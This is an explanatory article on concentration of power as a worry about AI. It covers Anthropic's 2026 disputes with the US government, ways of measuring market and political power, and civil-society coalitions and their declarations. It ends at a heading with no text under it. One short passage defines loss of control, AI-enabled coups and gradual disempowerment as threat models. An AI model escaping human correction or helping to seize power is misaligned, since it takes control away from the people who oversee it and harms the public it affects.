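# Concentration of power as a public concern about AI

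## What does concentration of power mean when people talk about AI?

Concentration of power means that a few people or bodies decide matters that affect many, with little check on them. Consolidation is the process that leads to it. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase refers to a worry about who controls the technology and whether anyone can hold them to account. People can have this worry whether they think AI is useful and fairly safe or overrated. Many who voice it belong to civil society, the organised groups outside government and business, such as campaigns, unions, charities, churches and research institutes. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

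### One supplier and its customers

Anthropic, for example, is an American company that makes a family of AI models called Claude. Federal contractors have worked with Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon signed its first direct contract with the company in 2025. Thousands of businesses also use Anthropic's models for tasks such as customer support and programming. A newsroom might use Claude to transcribe interviews and draft summaries.

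All these customers depend on decisions that Anthropic makes without them. The company trains the model, so it largely decides which requests the model will refuse. It also writes the terms of use and can change or withdraw a model. The head of an Indian law and policy research firm told Mint, in *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, that a business built on someone else's model is "entirely at the mercy of the model provider".

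Two disputes in 2026 suggest that this is about half right. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to declare the company essential to national security or to declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. On 27 February he chose the second, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon switched to another supplier, which gives some idea of how much the department relied on Claude.

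In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in late November Morse thought the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

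The other dispute moved faster. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. It had roughly 90 minutes to do so. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

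The shutdown is weak evidence about the damage that dependence on AI does, though it is much better evidence about who can order a switch-off. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* describes a shock to businesses around the world, but Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, points out that Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, so there was little to disrupt. Older Claude models stayed online, and one Indian medical research group that Mint interviewed went back to one of them.

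It also shows who could check whom. Customers can leave a supplier, but this takes time, while the government can override the supplier within hours. Courts can restrain the government, though in the Pentagon dispute a preliminary injunction took a month and the full ruling took six. A British hospital or an Indian start-up has much less ability to check either the supplier or the government, since its staff have no vote in American elections and no seat on Anthropic's board. Bodies that can check a dominant actor, such as courts, unions, the press, rival firms and voters, are usually called countervailing power.

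### Market share, political power and control of the systems

People use "concentration of power" for at least three different things, and the Anthropic case pulls them apart.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of the sales or capacity in a market. Competition authorities often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent:

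$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000, four equal firms give 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Because the index uses only market shares, it doesn't measure whether the firms can influence a minister.

Political power is the ability to make, block or escape binding public decisions. It can exist without a concentrated market. In many rich countries, farming consists of thousands of small producers, whose lobbies win subsidies year after year. A company can also have a strong market position but too little political power to block a decision against it. Anthropic had one of the most sought-after products in its industry, but it could not stop the US government, which was not selling a rival model, from taking the product off the world market.

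Concentration of power can also refer to control over what AI systems do, which is separate from market power. This control belongs to whoever trains a model, sets its restrictions or gives it instructions. A university laboratory can have complete control of a small model that has no market share, and a company that dominates the chip market may have no say in what Claude refuses to write.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals court's majority at some length. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but was concerned that the company might shape Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered both authorised and necessary. On that view, control of the model gives a private firm a veto over part of a public decision. The dissenting judge read the law differently and held that a contractor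 that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting. Each side in effect accused the other of unaccountable power, so disliking concentrated power is not enough to decide whom to support.

Much of the writing on this subject shifts from one meaning to another. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, moves directly from the cost of large-scale AI to market concentration, and then to "disproportionate influence" over policy. The last step may well be right, but it needs its own evidence. Market concentration could lead to such influence through regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, separates the concerns more clearly. It lists monopolistic practices as one concern and accountability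 as another, because a few corporate boards could set the direction of AI worldwide.

### The layers of the AI supply chain

Where a firm sits in the AI supply chain affects which of these kinds of power it can have. The supply chain consists of the layers needed to provide AI:

- **Chips.** Specialised processors do the enormous number of calculations that AI requires.
- **Data centres and cloud services.** Companies house the chips in large buildings, supply them with electricity and cooling, and rent out their use over the internet.
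- **Models.** A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, on large amounts of data. It then runs the model and usually charges for access.
- **Applications.** Other firms build products for a particular use on top of a model, such as a tool for lawyers or a customer-service assistant.

Each layer depends on those before it, so a refusal to supply one layer also affects the layers after it. Governments had already used this dependence at the first layer by restricting exports of advanced chips. Industry executives told Mint that Fable 5 was the first known case of export controls on a model itself.

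A developer's control over a model also depends on how it releases the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers reached it through Anthropic's own service. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. The developer can stop distributing the model but can't switch off copies already on other people's machines. Those people still need chips or a cloud provider, so an open release reduces the developer's control over the model without reducing the control that chip and cloud companies have.

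### Who could hold the power, and why AI systems are a different case

Companies are the most familiar candidates for holding concentrated power, but governments are candidates too, as the June order showed. ITU lists a small number of countries, along with corporations, as controlling most of the computing infrastructure, talent and data for frontier AI. A small group inside a company or a state can also hold concentrated power, even when the institution as a whole looks well supervised. A company may answer in practice to one chief executive. The "US government" that blacklisted Anthropic was the President and a cabinet secretary, and a judge of the same government ruled against them.

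Some writers count AI systems themselves among the holders of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a fourth centre of power beside the state, enterprises and the people. This is useful for tracing influence, because a chatbot that answers millions of questions affects what people believe, whether or not anyone planned it. But it blurs the difference between power that a person or institution holds through AI and the power of a system that no one directs. Others can in principle sue a person or institution, vote them out, compete with them or bargain with them, while it is unclear how these remedies would work against an undirected system.

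Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Spreading ownership of AI more widely would not obviously prevent this, and might make it harder to prevent. In an AI-enabled coup, by contrast, a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI instead of human supporters, so some people benefit throughout. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work they depend on. It is harder to classify because it could leave a few people in charge, or nobody. Any of these might end in lock-in, an arrangement of power that later generations cannot realistically undo.

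### A proposal for measuring power

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) sketches a possible improvement on market share as a measure of power. It starts from a definition by the political scientists Robert Dahl and Bruce Stinebrickner, in which power is a relation among human actors where the wishes of one affect what another does, or is inclined to do, in the direction the first wants. Under this definition, a company has no single amount of power, because its power differs in each relationship, such as with a ministry or a university.

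For each pair Kim and colleagues propose to record four main dimensions, taken from Dahl's work of 1957. *Bases* are the resources an actor can draw on, which do nothing by themselves. *Means* are the ways of putting them to use. *Scope* is the range of the other party's behaviour that these can affect, and *degree* is how much they change the probability of each action within it. The proposal adds the cost to each side. The dispute over Claude could be filled in roughly like this:

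| Dimension | Anthropic over the Pentagon | US government over Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Claude and the ability to train it | Legal authority; contracts |
| Means | Terms of use, built-in refusals, updates | Blacklisting, export controls |
| Scope | What the Pentagon does with Claude | Whom Anthropic serves; which limits it sets |
| Degree | High for tasks Claude refuses, until the Pentagon switches supplier | Near total for access to Fable 5; slight for the two limits on military use |
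| Cost to the one exerting power | Loss of military business | Litigation; loss of a working tool |
| Cost to the one complying | Forgoing some uses | Lost customers or abandoned limits |

A single score for "government power over AI firms" would hide the differences in the degree row. The same government could shut down a product in an evening but could not get two clauses removed from a contract in months of pressure.

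The index is only a proposal, and Kim and colleagues have collected no scores and report no trend. They recommend that experts from universities, industry, government and civil society agree on the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys. They tentatively suggest that the technology sector is gaining power relative to everyone else, citing cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. This evidence is weak because all three are changes in resources, and they warn elsewhere in the paper against reducing power to resources. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could just as well help the sector's rivals and critics. Kim and colleagues do not aim to eliminate every disparity, since governments arguably ought to have more say over regulation than companies do.

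The index also concentrates on power that somebody exercises, whereas much of the worry about AI is about power held in reserve. The appeals court relied on that second kind. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the scholar Susan Strange's broader idea of structural power, the capacity to shape the framework within which others act. On that view, control of finance, cloud platforms and technical standards matters even if the people who hold it never make a threat. Structural power is probably closer to what campaigners mean and much harder to measure.

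### Where the worry comes from

The fear that private economic power threatens self-government is much older than AI. When the US Congress debated its first antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, Senator John Sherman argued that a people unwilling to accept a king in politics should not accept one over the production and sale of necessities. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, made a similar case against the trusts of his day. From the late 1970s, American courts took a narrower view and asked mainly whether a firm's conduct harmed consumers, usually through higher prices. That test was hard to apply to free search engines and social networks.

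The older argument returned in the 2010s, in campaigns against large technology platforms. The label "Big Tech" became popular around 2013 and deliberately echoed "Big Tobacco" and "Big Oil". Employees organised inside the companies, and local campaigns won bans on facial recognition in several cities. In 2014 the legal scholars Zephyr Teachout and Lina Khan published an article linking market structure to political power. By 2021 Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. By then, several members of the AI Now Institute, a research group founded in 2017, had joined the agency to advise her office on AI.

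A few months after ChatGPT appeared, Kak and Myers West (2023), in *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, called the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry "the core problem that AI presents". They argue that AI depends on resources that only a handful of firms own. These firms have the most data about people's behaviour and own the computing infrastructure that most AI start-ups must rent. They also benefit from talk of a race with China, which turns them into national assets that governments hesitate to restrain. The AI Now Institute's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, repeats the claim.

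The part about computing fits the supply chain well. The part about geopolitics looks less convincing after 2026, when the US government invoked national security to restrain an American developer twice in four months. It could still be true of the industry as a whole, since other suppliers can take the business of one that the government blacklists.

Accountability groups, such as AI Now, campaign on the present harms of AI and on corporate power. Safety campaigners, such as PauseAI and ControlAI, focus on catastrophic or extinction risk from AI.

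## How do civil society groups describe the problem?

Accountability groups, safety campaigners, unions, churches and people living near planned data centres distrust AI companies for different reasons. Since 2025, many of these groups have signed statements that describe much the same problem: a few companies decide how AI develops, and the people affected have little say.

Scholars of social movements call an account like this a frame. In a widely cited review from 2000, the sociologists Robert Benford and David Snow divide framing into three tasks. Diagnosis identifies a problem and someone to blame for it, prognosis proposes a remedy, and motivation gives people a reason to join in. A frame can be true, since the word only means that somebody has selected and arranged facts so that other people can act on them. Groups that share a diagnosis often want quite different remedies, so it helps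 to separate the two here.

### AI used "on us"

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (June 2025) gives the fullest version of the accountability groups' case. The institute thinks people spend too much time asking whether products such as ChatGPT are useful. It would rather ask whether OpenAI's power, and Microsoft's position behind it, are good for society. It wants its case to hold even if the technology works badly, as it believes the technology often does.

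Its central claim is that institutions use AI on people much more often than people use it for themselves. For example, an employer buys software that monitors its staff, a retailer sets a different price for each customer, or an immigration agency uses AI in enforcement. The people affected often don't know about the system. If they do, they can't see how it reached its result, and they may have no way to challenge a mistake. So each purchase shifts some power from these people to the institution.

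This can happen without a large AI company. A local council that buys a benefits-screening tool from a small start-up gains the same advantage over claimants. The claim therefore covers more than Big Tech, and splitting up Google wouldn't solve the problem.

The institute's word "predominantly" is hard to defend as a count. According to the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, 100 million people were using ChatGPT within two months of its release, presumably most of them by choice. The claim is easier to defend if it is about stakes, because a wrongly refused benefit matters more than a badly drafted email. Claimants also can't stop using the benefits office the way they could stop using a chatbot they dislike.

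The developers of large models were losing a lot of money in 2025. In a chapter called "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", the institute cited a $5 billion loss at OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion, and expected the bubble to burst. Cloud companies were safer, because the start-ups that rent their computers have to pay whether or not they make a profit. Google and Microsoft can also add AI to office software that customers already depend on, then raise the price. If the boom ends, these companies will still have their data centres and customers.

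The institute's claim that no profit-making use of AI was even on the horizon looks doubtful now that developers' revenues have grown so much. Its argument about cloud companies doesn't depend on a bust. The weak point of that argument is that cloud companies can also lose a great deal if they spend heavily on data centres for demand that never comes.

The institute also connects AI with cuts to public services. Its main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up in 2025 to shrink the federal government. The institute argues that the promise of efficiency through AI gave officials an acceptable justification for breaking up agencies and gathering citizens' data, and let them impose austerity without calling it that. It also cites MyCity, a New York City project that it says cost the city millions of dollars and brought the public little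 benefit.

It is hard to say how much AI contributed to DOGE's cuts. The administration wanted a smaller government and would probably have cut jobs without chatbots. But AI may have made the cuts look less harmful than they were. The effects could outlast DOGE, because an agency that has lost its experienced staff can't easily take work back from a supplier.

The institute trusts neither the companies nor, for the moment, the federal government, so it wants ordinary people to build power of their own. It calls worker organising the clearest way to do this, because staff who act together can influence whether and how an employer uses an AI system. It wants firm legal limits on the most harmful uses, rules for every stage of a model's life, and an end to companies assessing themselves. It also wants campaigners on wages, data centres and prices to treat the AI industry as a common opponent.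 However, only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, and collective bargaining does little for tenants or benefits claimants.

### The People's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, more than 90 organisations made the same complaint in a joint statement, the People's AI Action Plan, released days before President Trump's own AI plan. The AI Now Institute's announcement accused "Big Tech interests" of writing the President's version. The joint statement is blunter than *Artificial Power* and says that technology and oil lobbyists write the rules, while workers, patients and people who breathe the air near data centres suffer the consequences.

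The signatories describe the remedy in much less detail. They want AI policy to deliver well-being, shared prosperity, sustainability and security, and they leave the concrete measures to each organisation's own work. They are more definite about who should decide. They say teachers, workers, health-care staff, parents and the communities most affected should determine where institutions use AI, and should be able to rule out some systems.

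The members cover most of the organised American left. They include the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America East, Friends of the Earth, the civil rights group Color Of Change and a ministry of the United Church of Christ. The Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaign against monopolies in general, are also members. But no prominent conservative organisation is a member, and neither is PauseAI or ControlAI.

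### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Declaration of March 2026 drew support from a much wider political range. This time the invitation came from a safety group, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes several workshops where participants wrote the text, followed by a meeting in New Orleans to ratify it. *Keep The Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) dates the meeting to 26–28 January. About 90 people came, and *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that they didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. They included union representatives, church leaders, activists who had once drafted the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Trump's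 movement.

The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had published an earlier, more hopeful set of AI principles, whose supporters included Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said it also turned to civil society because he thought only the US government could have restrained the companies, and the government had backed them instead. The government's actions against Anthropic are a partial exception.

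The least popular position in the Declaration had the approval of 94 per cent of attendees. This is impressive for such a mixed group, but the institute had chosen the guests and drafted the preamble, and everyone there had good reason to set aside their disagreements.

The published text has 33 principles under five headings. Some press reports, including Dawn's, give 34, possibly because a version on the conference website lists the principle on honesty about capabilities twice. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has six principles under "Avoiding Concentration of Power", and each leaves a good deal open:

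| Principle | Demand | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No AI Monopolies | Avoid AI monopolies that concentrate power and stifle innovation | Whether to break firms up, regulate them or block mergers |
| Shared Prosperity | Share the economic benefits of AI broadly | Whether through wages, taxes, ownership or lower prices |
| No Corporate Welfare | Give AI companies no exemption from oversight and no bailouts | Whether tax breaks for data centres count |
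| Genuine Value Creation | Put real problems first | Who judges which problems are real |
| Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions | Require democratic support for AI's role in work, society and civic life | Which body decides, and in which country |
| Avoid Societal Lock-In | Keep humanity's future options open | How anyone would recognise lock-in early enough |

The principle on democratic authority rules out unilateral decrees by governments as well as companies. Genuine Value Creation has little to do with power. The demand most directly about political power is that AI companies must have no undue influence over the rules that govern them, and it appears elsewhere, under corporate accountability.

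The document's vagueness helps to explain who signed it, since a conservative who believes in competition and a socialist who would nationalise the data centres can both oppose AI monopolies. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on who controls digital technology, signed it but noted that the parts on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy.

By late November 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed. The individuals include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and President Trump's chief strategist Steve Bannon. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, also signed, so evidently not everyone in the industry sees the principle on monopolies as an accusation. The organisations include the American Federation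 of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, PauseAI and ControlAI.

The Future of Life Institute published the April list of signatories with its *New Poll* (2026), in which 69 per cent of likely American voters wanted to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits. The number of organisations on the list somewhat overstates the breadth of support, because several names appear twice and many signatories are tiny businesses. The overlap with the People's AI Action Plan is more telling. The teachers' federation, Public Citizen, the Economic Security Project and the Demand Progress Education Fund, among others, signed both. The AI Now Institute was not on the April list, but its co-founder Meredith Whittaker signed as president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal.

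The three texts compare as follows. "Superintelligence" here means AI that would far surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.

| | What is wrong | Who is responsible | What should be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute, *Artificial Power* | Institutions use AI on people who can't contest it, and a few firms own what AI depends on | Large technology companies and the officials who help them | Organise workers, ban the most harmful uses, end self-assessment by companies, pursue innovation without AI at its centre |
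| People's AI Action Plan | Industry shapes AI policy while the public bears the cost | Technology and oil lobbyists, the Trump administration | Let the people affected decide where institutions use AI, if at all |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Companies race to replace people, and power gathers in unaccountable institutions "and their machines" | AI companies, and a fringe that wants to alter or replace humanity | Keep humans in charge, prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, avoid monopolies, make companies and executives liable |

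Of the three, only the Declaration describes machines as gathering power. Its argument also relies on AI becoming very capable, whereas the AI Now Institute's argument would still hold even if AI products disappointed for a long time.

### Unions, churches, populists and groups outside the United States

Anti-monopoly groups say the problem began before ChatGPT and that AI mostly gives existing monopolists a new product. Their usual remedy is antitrust law, but a break-up can move power from one powerful company to another. After the US Justice Department proved that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, it asked the court to make the company sell its Chrome browser, and OpenAI offered to buy it. The AI Now Institute saw the offer as proof that even the best-known AI start-up needs a large firm's access to customers. The court later let Google keep Chrome.

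Unions care more about who decides in the workplace. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, signed the Declaration (the federation itself did not) and attached a statement. The statement supports the "spirit" of the principles but insists that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. It also asks for things the Declaration doesn't mention, such as stronger collective bargaining and a voice for workers in AI research. At the launch of the People's AI Action Plan, the president of National Nurses United said that nurses support AI that improves care and oppose AI that hospitals use to cut labour costs. Their objection is therefore to who decides what AI is used for.

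Religious bodies more often start with dignity and relationships, then turn to power. In *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson describes the New Orleans discussions for the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious groups into international policy debates. Participants compared large platforms to feudal manor houses, where most people get the bare minimum of digital life while the value goes to those at the top. They wanted unions and community organisations to act as a counterweight.

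A year earlier, the Vatican had warned in *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on AI, that the power of a few companies over mainstream AI applications raises serious ethical concerns, partly because someone could use it to steer public opinion for an industry's benefit. That May, the new pope, Leo XIV, linked his choice of name to Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. He described AI as part of another such revolution. Catholics can therefore criticise concentrated private power from within a tradition that is much older than the campaigns against Big Tech and isn't obviously left-wing.

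On the populist right, the best-known organisation is Humans First. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a former leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, and says that social media and the lack of regulation drew her to the issue. Joe Allen, a senior fellow there, used to report for Bannon's programme *War Room*. Bannon's complaint is similar to those in AI Now's reports. He says that the introduction of AI has lacked clarity, transparency and accountability, and that this is angering working-class people.

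The Miami Herald reports, however, that Humans First was spun out of the Center for AI Safety rather than started among Tea Party activists. The center has ties to effective altruism, a philosophy whose followers take a strong interest in AI risk. The newspaper also names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, as funders of some groups in the wider movement. Their funding is awkward for a campaign against the power of technology billionaires, but it doesn't show that the anger is artificial. Some people in the movement started without such help. Bart and Amy Snyder, Republican farmers in Indiana, began campaigning after they learned that a data centre would be built 300 yards from their home.

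Groups in the Global South often describe the problem as dependence on foreign firms. Their countries supply data, low-paid labour and sometimes electricity, while those firms make the decisions and keep most of the profits. In Nairobi in 2023, content moderators whose work had supported Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT decided to form a union. *The AI Resist List*, which collects examples of resistance from around the world, describes "empires of AI" built on the decisions of a "tiny elite". Indian start-ups made a similar complaint on commercial grounds when Fable 5 went offline.

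The American texts don't really address this, since more democratic control in Washington would still give a Kenyan hospital no say. Governments could instead build their own models and data centres. This reduces dependence on foreign companies, but if courts, the press and unions are too weak to check the government, it can give the government the control that a foreign company used to have.

### Why the theme joins groups that agree on little else

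One reason is that many separate grievances involve the same few companies, or their suppliers and customers. The Miami Herald describes an evangelical pastor in Texas who heard that an AI companion had nearly destroyed a friend's marriage, and a musician in Idaho who objected to AI songs made with copyrighted music. Neither they nor the Snyders, who worried about their water, had been politically active before. They have no policy in common, but they all believe the money from AI will go to Silicon Valley's richest people while everyone else pays. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," Bart Snyder said of people from other political camps.

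The other reason is that groups seeking different remedies, such as parents who want rules for chatbots and musicians who want payment for training data, have to ask the same legislators and meet some of the same lobbyists. In 2025 the AI industry sought a ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have threatened both groups' projects, along with rules on hiring software and much else, which gave people who had never worked together an immediate reason to do so. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said afterwards that anxiety about AI was creating "solidarities that maybe didn't exist before".

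The vote is also some evidence against the diagnosis. If the companies' influence were as complete as some campaigners suggest, they shouldn't have lost a nearly unanimous vote. They may do better when fewer people are watching, or senators may have wanted to protect their own states' powers.

The claim that a few companies are responsible for every harm also needs care. A small firm can make a chatbot that harms a teenager, and so could each of the companies created by breaking up a large one. Concentration better explains why a harm persists after people complain than why it happened. A campaign that treats these as the same question may choose a remedy that doesn't address some of its own members' problems.

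Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that PauseAI organised a march in London in late February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. About 300 people walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google at the march's peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. That is tiny for a London protest, but PauseAI had drawn only a few dozen people the summer before.

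The marchers had different worries. Three picture-book authors and illustrators feared that AI would copy and replace their work, many people mentioned data centres and water, and one computing graduate was concerned about human extinction. Power came up mainly in the speeches. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, barely mentioned AI and talked about holding technology monopolies to account. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the companies with their jobs, their data and their children, and got a loud "no" each time, an answer that people with different worries could give without resolving their differences.

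Transformer's reporter asked people about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, then at its height, and found that they hadn't been following it. These were only a handful of conversations, but it seems that this dispute, the most discussed struggle over control of AI, was not why people had come, and that organisers were the ones linking personal grievances to concentrated power.

### Where the members still conflict

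The disagreements were easier to see at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026. NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the attendees included actors, religious leaders and parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders and Bannon were the main attraction and spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people.

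Their complaints overlapped. Sanders said the public had had almost no input into AI and that technology leaders were making the decisions for profit. Bannon said those leaders had money and power but not the public's trust. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) found little sign that the two agreed on what to do. Sanders wanted Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty pausing advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to restrict exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

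These plans conflict with each other. A treaty would probably need Chinese and American experts to work out together how to check compliance, which is harder once the two countries have cut contact. Bannon's proposal would also be difficult for much of the left to accept. The People's AI Action Plan, whose members include an Asian American civil rights organisation, objects to the use of AI in immigration enforcement.

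Sanders's domestic plan also goes beyond the Declaration. He announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the Declaration would allow it after a broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Such a ban fits poorly with the view of the AI Now Institute, which regards talk of human-level AI as a myth that serves the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out in April that safety campaigners' new allies don't necessarily share their most extreme fears.

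Another dispute, which the coalition has mostly avoided, concerns the role of the state. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, officials would have to inspect data centres and perhaps decide who may train a large model. Unions and progressives tend to see this kind of public authority as the answer to private power. Many conservatives who signed the Declaration have spent their careers opposing it, and the accountability groups have reason to distrust it after seeing what DOGE did with federal data. The phrase "democratic support" is broad enough to cover all these positions, but the disagreement would surface once someone had to draft a law.

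After the ban on state laws was defeated, Kak said that it is easy to agree on what people don't want and much harder to say what they do want. Many of these groups helped to stop the ban, but they have no common bill to put in its place. In the week of the Assembly, the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on an AI bill after all, one meant to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres.

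## How high does concentration of power rank among people's worries about AI?

About seven in ten Americans think large technology companies have too much power, and nearly as many thought so before ChatGPT existed. But when people compare concentration of power with other worries about AI, they rank several others above it. It came fifth of 16 in a 2025 American study and thirteenth of about 50 in a global survey of AI researchers. The evidence that it is a leading concern is strongest for people who work on AI and democracy professionally, but that evidence comes from interviews that didn't rank concerns.

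### Activists

No well-known survey asks AI activists to rank their worries, so claims about what matters most to them depend on indirect evidence.

The AI Now Institute has called concentrated power the core problem since 2023, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration gives it one of five headings. Founding texts like these are good evidence of what their drafters care about, but much weaker evidence of what supporters care about, because a signature covers the whole document. A parent worried about chatbots and an economist worried about monopolies could both sign the same declaration.

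Protest reports better reflect what ordinary participants think, but they depend on whom a reporter meets. The London march in February 2026 suggested that organisers care more about concentrated power than marchers do. This would be fairly easy to check at other protests. Sociologists studying demonstrations often hand questionnaires to marchers at regular intervals along the route, and they could ask an open question about AI before the speeches begin.

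### Organised groups

For organised groups there is a ranking, but it ranks remedies.

*10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a consultation before the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted in February 2025. The online platform Make.org, the university Sciences Po, the AI and Society Institute and France's National Digital Council gathered views from more than 11,000 citizens and more than 200 expert organisations. The paper lists risk thresholds for AI, holding companies to their commitments, and a role for civil society among the main areas of concern. Two of these are about accountability, though a company could keep all its promises and still dominate the market. Because people choose whether to take part in a consultation, these 11,000 citizens may represent the wider public less well than 1,000 people in a good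 poll.

At a side event during the summit, 61 participants heard the results and proposed ways to fill gaps in the rules. The organisers condensed the proposals into 15 priorities, and later into ten. Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, then asked civil society groups to rank the ten. Each first-place ranking earned ten points, each second-place ranking nine, and so on. Forty-four organisations replied anonymously between 15 and 25 February.

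Legally binding "red lines" against the most dangerous systems came first, with an average of 7.25 points, followed by independent audits of general-purpose AI with 6.52. Crisis-response plans scored 5.98 and whistleblower protection 5.27. An option on sustainability, equity and labour protections, probably the closest to what the accountability groups want, came ninth with 3.57.

None of the ten options was to break up large companies, limit their lobbying or build public alternatives. An organisation that considered concentrated power the root of every other problem could not record that view, and might well have voted for audits. The absence of such an option is slight evidence that the 61 participants had other priorities, but the organisers could also have lost a proposal about monopolies when they merged the list. Jeanmaire and colleagues call the sample modest and don't claim that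 it represents civil society as a whole.

The Packard Foundation, an American charity, has much better evidence that the theme is pervasive. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) reports on interviews with 40 people in the summer and autumn of 2025. They included funders, researchers and campaigners from organisations such as the Ford Foundation, the Brennan Center for Justice and Data & Society. A few came from elsewhere, including Google's Jigsaw unit and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The interviewees spoke on condition that they would not be quoted by name.

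Shevin and colleagues report that concerns about corporate power and control over infrastructure came up in nearly every area they discussed with interviewees. Interviewees seldom raised AI's effect on jobs on their own, although many were alarmed once somebody else did. Based on most polls of the public, one would expect jobs to come up more often than corporate power.

The interviews were about AI and democracy, and people asked about democracy will naturally talk about power, so their answers don't show that concentration of power is this field's top concern. The same 40 people might have started with jobs if the subject had been AI and the economy. Shevin and colleagues also give no counts, so "everywhere" could mean nearly all the interviewees or only the half who talked most. They interviewed no venture capitalists or enthusiasts for faster AI development, and only a few people close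 to the Trump administration.

Funders' opinions are unusually influential because campaign groups need grants. One interviewee wished more philanthropy would focus on concentrated corporate power in AI, so funding apparently lagged behind the concern.

### AI researchers

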